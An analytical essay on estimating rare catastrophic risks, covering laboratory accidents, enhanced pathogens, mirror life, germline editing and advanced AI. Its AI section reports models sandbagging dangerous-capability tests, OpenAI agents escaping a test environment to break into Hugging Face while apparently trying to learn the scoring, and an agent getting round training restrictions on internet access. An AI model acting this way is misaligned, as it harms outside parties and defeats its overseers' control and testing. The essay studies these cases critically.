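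Governments sometimes hide accidents too. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. In autumn 2026, Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, died of pneumonia. Early reports said she had caught plague in the laboratory. *The Plague That Never Wasn't*, by the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), reports that Russia told the World Health Organization the cause was unknown and denied any laboratory infection. The denial may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The Irish Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026) links their mistrust to the secrecy of Soviet weapons research.

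Better incident reporting would help. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the American guidelines on recombinant DNA with rules for all research on biological hazards. Laboratories the agency supports would have to report every incident at the two highest security levels, as well as any confirmed or suspected staff infection.

### Deadlier mousepox and airborne bird flu

Most of these accidents involved naturally occurring pathogens. The record for deliberately altered pathogens is much shorter, and two sets of experiments dominate the debate about them.

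In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice modified mousepox, a virus that doesn't normally kill mice. As Beckstead and Ord recount, the new version unexpectedly killed 60% of infected mice, including mice that were immune to the original. Two years later an American team raised the figure to 100%, although it also found treatments that protected the mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the Australian result showed that researchers can make a virus far more dangerous without meaning to.

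The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States announced that they had deliberately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. An American advisory board first asked journals to withhold the details, then supported publication in 2012.

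Supporters of the work said it would help scientists develop vaccines and recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Opponents replied that it did little for vaccines, and that laboratories sequence natural samples too slowly to give early warning. They also pointed out that genes interact, so a mutation that makes one strain contagious may do nothing in another, and a list of dangerous mutations could mislead the people watching for them.

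The experiments showed that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, which some virologists had doubted. They could not show whether the altered virus would spread between people, and testing that would have been unethical.

### Why natural pandemics are a poor guide

Natural selection takes time to limit how deadly a disease can be. In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits that caught it. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original, because rabbits with those strains lived longer and infected more of the others. By then, the virus had killed most of the rabbits in Australia.

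Diseases that have circulated among people for centuries have already been through this process, but a newly designed virus would not have been. Its designer could choose traits that selection rarely favours together, such as a long period without symptoms and a high death rate. An attacker could release it in many cities at once. But such a virus is hard to design for the same reason the ferret results were hard to interpret. A change that improves one trait often weakens another, and nobody can be sure of the combined effect without testing it.

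Without a useful frequency to start from, people have turned to forecasts. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports the results of a tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. Each group estimated the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years:

| Type of pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
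|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected engineered pathogens to be a bigger threat than natural ones by 2100. Their estimates for engineered pathogens by that date differ by a factor of about 2.6, but Clancy finds that the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of human extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters'. The wider gap is unsurprising, because people have seen pandemics that killed more than 1% of humanity but have never seen human extinction. Clancy considers these the best forecasts available and leans towards the superforecasters, though neither group has a record of predicting events like these.

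### How likely is an escape to start a pandemic?

The tournament covered deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The best-known estimates for accidents alone come from a dispute over the ferret experiments and differ by a factor of millions.

In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that a laboratory working with a contagious flu would cause an uncontrolled outbreak. American records showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start such an outbreak, which gave between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. If the resulting pandemic killed seven million people, the official toll of Covid-19, even the lower figure would mean an average of 700 deaths for each year that a laboratory did this work.

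Fouchier replied in 2015 that records from other laboratories did not apply to his own. His staff had extra protection, including vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine plans, and he lowered the risk estimate for each precaution. He concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

He was right that general laboratory records are a poor guide to the risks of contagious flu. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents and 11 infections, none of which spread to anyone else. But most of those infections involved bacteria that seldom pass between people. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) found that *Salmonella* and *E. coli* caused six of nine incidents. Such cases show how often workers make mistakes, but not what would happen if a mistake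 involved a contagious flu.

Still, Fouchier's figure is far too low to believe. Multiplying the effects of the precautions together ignores any error that defeats several of them. In 2014, an American government laboratory sent colleagues a sample of mild bird flu without realising that it also contained H5N1. Anyone who chose precautions to suit the mild virus would have got all of them wrong. By the formula that Ord and colleagues used for collider reports, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is correct raises the risk to at least 1 in 10 million a year. That is over 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

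The chance of stopping an outbreak is uncertain too. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated accidental flu escapes, and health officials never detected 5% to 15% of them. In the simulations, officials could contain an outbreak with more than 90% reliability only if each patient infected no more than 1.5 others on average.

Experience will not settle the dispute soon. By the rule of three, 100 laboratory-years without a pandemic would exclude only a risk above 3% a year, which is about 30 times the higher of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. In 2016 Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy the US government had hired to assess this research, concluded that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections. Studying ordinary mistakes, such as spills and torn gloves, would be a fairly cheap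 way to narrow the range.

### American policy in 2026

The US government now refuses to fund whole categories of dangerous experiments instead of weighing the risk of each one. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), federal agencies may not fund research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body will review borderline projects. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who welcomes the policy, reads it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* as banning work like the ferret experiments.

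Even some people who wanted stricter rules have doubts about the policy. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), Lipsitch thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gronvall expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. About 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the country should pay for safer laboratories instead of risking the loss of research that helps detect and treat disease.

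The policy deals only partly with surprises like the mousepox result. A project needs special review if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think one is possible but highly unlikely. The mousepox experiment might therefore not have needed review. However, researchers who unexpectedly create something more dangerous must now stop at once and tell their funding agency within 24 hours.

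Privately funded research is a larger gap. The government says it needs new legislation to stop all such work, and for now it only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar rules. It gave its agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance.

### Mirror bacteria

One footnote in the American policy extends the funding ban to mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

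In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism unless there was strong evidence that it would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds while preparing a 299-page technical report. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

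The scientists argue that a mirror bacterium might multiply in the body before the immune system responded properly. The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. To produce a strong antibody response, immune cells also have to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, and the body's enzymes are poor at cutting mirror proteins. The scientists also argue that, outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not copy themselves in a mirror bacterium, and microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest it. It would find less food than its natural rivals because it could not use many ordinary nutrients. But some nutrients have no left or right form, and the scientists think these could be enough for it to spread.

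Each step rests on known biology, but nobody has observed the complete sequence. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers pointed out that mirror molecules might make infection harder, because many bacteria attack cells with molecules that have to fit the cells. The scientists who gave the warning had considered this. People with severe immune deficiencies can die from bacteria that have no special means of attack, so a microbe may only need to grow unchecked. These deaths are a reasonable partial precedent, although those bacteria can eat ordinary food.

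Even a sceptic has reason to take the warning seriously. Suppose a mirror bacterium could cause a disaster only if it escaped, found enough food, evaded immune systems and outgrew its natural competitors. If a sceptic gives each condition a 1 in 10 chance, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the bacterium would be worth £10 billion for manufacturing drugs, and that the disaster would cost £100 trillion, roughly the world's output for a year. The expected loss would equal the benefit if the probability of disaster were about 1 in 10,000, so the sceptic would be undecided, and anyone slightly more worried should oppose making the bacterium.

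Chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without a living organism, so the extra benefit of the bacterium may be smaller than in this example. They can also test for some of the feared dangers safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce.

A small trial of the bacterium itself would be much harder to justify. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report arguing that governments cannot rely on warning signs or respond afterwards, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, researchers could expose mice to altered bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

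There is still no international ban on creating mirror life. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned of possible catastrophe. The American funding ban followed that July. No government has made it a crime to create mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is needed so early. They also disagree about where it should begin, since a discovery that makes mirror drugs cheaper could also bring researchers closer to making a mirror bacterium. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict.

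### The children born in China

Germline editing has only a tiny record. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. About 1% of people of northern European descent have no working copy of it, and most seem healthy. But the twins did not receive the mutation these people have. One twin apparently kept a working copy of the gene, and He Jiankui's data suggested that the edits differed from cell to cell. He has said that the children are well, but no independent doctors have published an examination of them.

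The effects of even the natural mutation have been hard to judge. In 2019, researchers using the records of about 400,000 British volunteers reported that people without a working copy of the gene were 21% more likely to die early, but they withdrew the finding within months because of an error in the data. Since records from that many people did not quickly settle the effects of a common mutation, three children are too few to show what new ones do.

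### Unintended edits in embryos

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the cut, which embryos often do badly. In 2020, Dieter Egli's team in New York found that about half of the cuts it made in human embryos stayed unrepaired, which often led to the loss of all or part of a chromosome. Kathy Niakan's team in London reported in 2021 that about 16% of the embryo cells it examined had unintended changes near the target. Both figures are far too high for a fertility clinic, though neither is a general error rate, because the teams edited different genes and counted different kinds of damage.

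Base editing, a newer technique, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the studies, said she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier, but that this work had reopened the possibility. Other scientists warned that significant obstacles remain.

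Clinics would also have trouble checking the embryos they used. A laboratory can take an embryo apart to measure errors thoroughly, but a clinic can remove only a few cells from an embryo it plans to implant. If the edit worked in only some cells, the sample could look perfect while the rest of the embryo carried an error. Clinics would therefore have to rely on results from destroyed embryos to support the claim that the next one is safe. After 20 embryos without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate would still be about 14% per embryo.

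### What patients can and cannot show

Doctors already use gene editing to treat patients, and a company might cite that experience as evidence of safety. American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. Doctors in Britain first used base editing on a teenager with leukaemia in 2022, and have since treated eight other children and two adults. In 2025, American doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder.

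The record of gene editing in patients is good evidence of how accurately an editing tool finds its target, but weaker evidence of what happens to an embryo. For blood diseases, doctors usually edit cells outside the body and can test a sample before returning them to the patient. An error in one of these cells may do no harm, and the patient's children will not inherit it. If the error occurs in a single-cell embryo, it can end up in every part of the body, including the eggs or sperm. Early embryos also repair DNA differently from adult cells. A patient with leukaemia may accept serious risks because the disease is likely to be fatal, but a healthy embryo might never have needed the treatment.

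Following the three edited children for longer would add evidence about safety only slowly. If all three stay healthy, that rules out with 95% confidence only harms that affect more than about 63% of such children. They are seven or eight years old, so nobody can yet know whether the edits affect their fertility or their risk of cancer in middle age. If a harmful change needs two copies to cause disease, the disease might not appear for many generations, until two descendants who carry the change have a child together.

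Detecting a rare effect would require many more people. Suppose an illness normally affects 1 person in 1,000 by age 40, and editing doubles the risk. Among 1,000 edited people, doctors should expect two cases instead of one. But an unedited group of that size would have at least two cases about 26% of the time, so two cases would prove little. Detecting the difference reliably would take several thousand edited people and 40 years, and many of them would have had children by then.

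### A moratorium or a small trial

In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including one of the inventors of CRISPR, proposed in *Nature* that countries ban clinical germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide individually whether to allow it. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

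Several companies are working towards it anyway. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie shows reporters a laboratory where her company tests editing tools on cells from donated embryos. She argues that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis, and that editing could spare the next generation. Another company, Preventive, is doing similar research in San Francisco.

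Fewer people need embryo editing than the number with these diseases suggests, because couples can already have several embryos tested and choose one without the mutation. If both parents carry one copy of the cystic fibrosis mutation, on average three in four embryos should be free of the disease. Editing is necessary only in rarer cases, such as when both parents have the disease and every embryo would inherit it. It might also help couples who produce too few embryos to choose from. The benefit could be large for these couples, but an early trial would be hard to justify for anyone else.

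Some supporters of germline editing want to do more than prevent disease. Undark describes a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, where participants also discussed making people more intelligent. Intelligence depends on a great many genes, so raising it would probably require many edits at once, which would increase the chance of error. A child who would have been healthy anyway would probably also gain much less than one spared a disease.

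A ten-year moratorium would be useful if researchers continued to study embryos, animals and edited patients during it. They could learn how often editing damages chromosomes, and might find ways to make such damage rare. But they still wouldn't know how edited children fare in adulthood, because no more would have been created. The first trial would be risky whenever it took place, but ten years of research could make the risk smaller and easier to estimate.

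If a country allowed a trial of germline editing, it could begin with a handful of families who had no alternative and stop if the children became ill. A mistake would endanger almost no one else, unlike the escape of a contagious pathogen. But the children could not consent, and stopping the trial would not undo their edits. When the children grew up, officials could offer to test their embryos, but could hardly forbid them to have children.

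About 70 countries prohibit germline editing, according to Hunt. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos in 2021, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering an application for a trial. American companies can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, so they can collect data on errors while the ban is in place.

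## Advanced AI

It will take decades to learn how three gene-edited children fare in adulthood. Experience with advanced AI accumulates much faster, because hundreds of millions of people use it every week. But companies release new models so often that much of this experience comes from models that are no longer the most capable.

### A record that keeps restarting

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that they had held it for a median of about seven weeks.

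At the pace Epoch AI recorded, a harm that takes a year to appear would come to light after about seven newer models had taken the lead. People can keep using a model after it loses the lead, however. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even when the two scores are within the margin of error, and several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear gains.

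For common harms, heavy use makes up for the short time that AI systems have been in use. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. If a tenth of them used one model once a week, it would be used 490 million times in seven weeks. By the rule of three, a visible failure that never occurred in that time would probably occur less than about once in 160 million uses.

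Few past uses of AI models resemble the situations people fear most, such as a model working for days with access to important computer systems, or a user seriously trying to make a weapon. The record of past use therefore provides little evidence about these harms, even if it includes a great many routine requests.

An older model's safety record is also evidence about its successor only to the extent that the two are similar. Suppose each new leading model has a 95% chance of being at least as safe as the one it replaces. After 17 replacements, the chance that every one met that standard is 0.95^17, or about 42%. Developers also fix faults, so the latest model may well be safer than the first. But they would need new evidence to show this, especially since new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues note.

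### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers try to make up for the lack of precedent by testing models before release. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that these tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests.

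Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In some experiments, they scored unusually low on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

If a model can recognise a test, a good result can provide very little evidence of safety. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would behave dangerously in use. If a safe model always passes the test and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 2%. If a dangerous model passes 90% of the time because it can usually recognise the test, a pass lowers the probability only to about 18%.

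Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in such experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. That uncertainty applies to reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can handle most of AI's dangers as they appear, much as they did with earlier inventions. They write that viewing AI as normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), and they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. Narayanan's short answer on catastrophic risks, in his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, is "We have work to do but we're on track."

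Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow economic change because a new AI ability is of little use to a company until someone builds a product around it, reorganises the work and satisfies regulators. Each step gives people time to notice problems. Criminals can skip these steps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about deliberate misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps defenders as much as attackers.

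Their best evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded by fixing flaws faster, testing software automatically and paying people who reported weaknesses. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

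Kapoor and Narayanan call this kind of protection resilience, and they prefer it to restricting what AI companies can release. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because these measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would need ever more control over what companies and researchers publish.

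They expect the change to cause some harm. They say that AI-assisted attacks pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids, that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, and that governments have done too little to build resilience.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve, and that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Much of the dispute is about how much time people will have between the first signs of a danger and its worst effects.

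Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case on fraud and ordinary cyber attacks, because these happen often and most victims recover. Their approach is weaker against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it, as Bostrom argued about existential risks in general. It also depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable software, and attackers can download an equally capable model six months after the first one appears, the hospitals will be exposed for 18 months. This is a reason to start replacing the software early and to value even a few months' delay in attackers' access to such a model.

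### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a version of the Collingridge dilemma that makes it hard to decide when to regulate AI. AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts on early evidence may adopt useless or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

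Evidence about advanced AI can become outdated within months. A review published in February 2026 found that AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer, reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. It relied on work published before December 2025. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on another company for days.

Some of the evidence already exists but is not public. Developers know what problems arose in training and how their models performed in internal tests, but they often have commercial reasons not to share this. Better disclosure would ease the dilemma without requiring new research.

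Breaking a feared outcome into parts also helps. Bengio and colleagues say that people would lose control of an AI system only if it had the ability to undermine their control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Researchers can look for each of these before all three occur together. A developer could promise to add safeguards, or to stop, if a test finds one of them.

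In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of advanced AI. Unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, these documents typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, so outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company has broken its promises.

The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as a duty to report incidents.

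### Doubts about present methods

Other researchers think the worst fears are misplaced because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic of the present approach. In September 2026, the French magazine *Alliancy* quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about how the physical world works.

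He has also argued that mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. On this view, a model that writes a good paragraph may still be very unlikely to complete a long plan.

The argument holds only if the mistakes stay uncorrected. A model that catches nine out of ten of its own errors would complete the 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures this, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Those tasks are mostly in software, where a program can check whether the work succeeds, so progress may be slower where checking is harder.

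LeCun could be right that human-level intelligence needs a different approach. That would be good evidence against some of the most extreme scenarios, but a system can do serious damage without matching a person's intelligence in every way. The agents that attacked another company in July were built with current methods.

### The forecasting tournament

The tournament that produced forecasts about engineered pathogens also covered AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

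The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, as Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Each group was also divided. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, while another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

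The institute tried to find out why in a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from broader views of how the world works, such as how quickly societies change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. Much of the dispute was about speed, because over the next thousand years the sceptics also thought a very bad outcome from AI fairly likely, at 30% compared with the worried group's 40%.

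Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
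| Score reached on a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The last result alone favours the specialists by about 3.7 to 1. Treating all four as independent would overstate this as about 65 to 1.

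These results are stronger evidence about the speed of progress than about what powerful AI would do. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, for example, and the specialists expected an even lower price for green hydrogen than the superforecasters did. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to hold one view of extinction risk than another.

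A superforecaster whose low estimate depended on slow progress should therefore raise it, while one who expected people to keep control of powerful AI whenever it arrived has less reason to do so. The tournament's median figures don't show how many superforecasters reasoned each way.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Researchers can sometimes test a feared danger directly instead of asking for forecasts or waiting for an accident. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The models could provide a great deal of information about biology, but nobody knew how much this would help someone with no practical laboratory skills.

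In a randomised trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use AI models, and the other had only ordinary internet resources. Both tried laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus.

In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is about four people against five, a difference too small to be informative on its own. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

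The trial's result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, or a novice with more time.

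The trial's biggest limitation is its age. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared about six months later. Models at the top of Epoch AI's index hold their lead for a median of seven weeks, so six months is long enough for the lead to change about four times. Repeating the trial with each new generation would at least show a trend, and researchers could prepare the laboratory and recruit participants before a model was ready.

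### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could carry out cyber attacks, the agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over roughly four and a half days. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored.

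ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that both companies called the incident "unprecedented". Other cases soon came to light when Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

The incident is strong evidence about containment. Suppose one engineer had put the chance of such an escape in a year of testing at 1%, and another at 50%. The escape shifts the odds towards the second engineer's estimate by a factor of 50. The incident also exposed a weakness in monitoring, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

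The incident is much weaker evidence about human extinction. Suppose it had a 90% chance of happening if AI is on course for a catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because careless testing could cause a break-in either way. Someone who began with a 10% probability of catastrophe should raise it to about 14%. Someone who had thought an escape nearly impossible unless AI was extremely dangerous should raise it by much more.

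Several features of the case limit what it implies. OpenAI had asked the agents to look for ways to attack computer systems, which is unlike most ordinary use. Dubach separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do, and engineers can correct what the system allows without changing how the models behave. People also regained control. To cause a much larger disaster, agents would have to keep running while people tried to shut them down, and Bengio and colleagues found in February that models could not reliably complete the key steps in copying themselves elsewhere.

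However, the agents harmed an outside company without anyone telling them to attack it. If a more capable group of agents escaped in the same way, the same weakness in monitoring would give it days to act.

How much other developers can learn depends on what OpenAI publishes. Helen Toner of Georgetown University wanted the company to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood published reports in August. American law has long required similar disclosure from nuclear plants, but these reports were voluntary.

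### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a model it had not yet released, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety rules. Roughly, a model at that level could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

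No model had reached the critical level before, so OpenAI had no record of what happens when one does. It chose to treat the danger as real until it could show otherwise, as drug regulators do with an untested medicine. On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

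The company judged that the August warning was not a false alarm. The case for the similar decisions about weapons in 2025 looks less clear, because models of that time gave novices little measurable help in Hong and colleagues' trial. But the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and safeguards on a model are a much smaller burden than a ban. Adding them was reasonable given what the companies knew.

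The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the tests as much as the model. It applies whether a danger has a 1% or a 90% probability, though these may call for different responses. If models improve faster than the tests, developers will have to use the phrase for almost every release, and it will no longer distinguish the dangerous models from the others. Repeated releases without a disaster could also make the warning seem routine, a form of the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe.

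OpenAI wrote the definition of "critical", ran the tests and decided on the response. It had good reasons to be careful, since a serious attack by its model would be disastrous for the company, but it also had a strong commercial reason to release the model. Most of the people who would suffer from an attack had no say.

### Calls to slow development

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

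The case for slowing AI development is that safety evidence could keep pace with new models. A study like the novice trial takes about six months from laboratory work to publication. If leading models kept their position for a year instead of seven weeks, researchers could finish such a study while its results still applied to the best model available.

A delay has this value only if people use it to learn, as biologists did after the recombinant DNA moratorium. A fixed pause in AI development with no plan for research would mostly postpone the benefits and the risks. It would still give hospitals and other vulnerable organisations more time to improve their defences.

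Those biologists also found it easier to stop, since few of them stood to lose much money by waiting. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and one that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to restrictions applies here too, since other developers are only months behind. An agreement that covered only the leading companies would therefore provide limited extra time. Critics can also argue that a slowdown would benefit those companies. That is a fair reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

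On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The company stopped that training run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Making the length of the pause depend on what the company has to learn is better than setting a number of weeks in advance. But OpenAI alone decides when it is confident enough, and the outside evaluators it admitted in November can see only part of the evidence.
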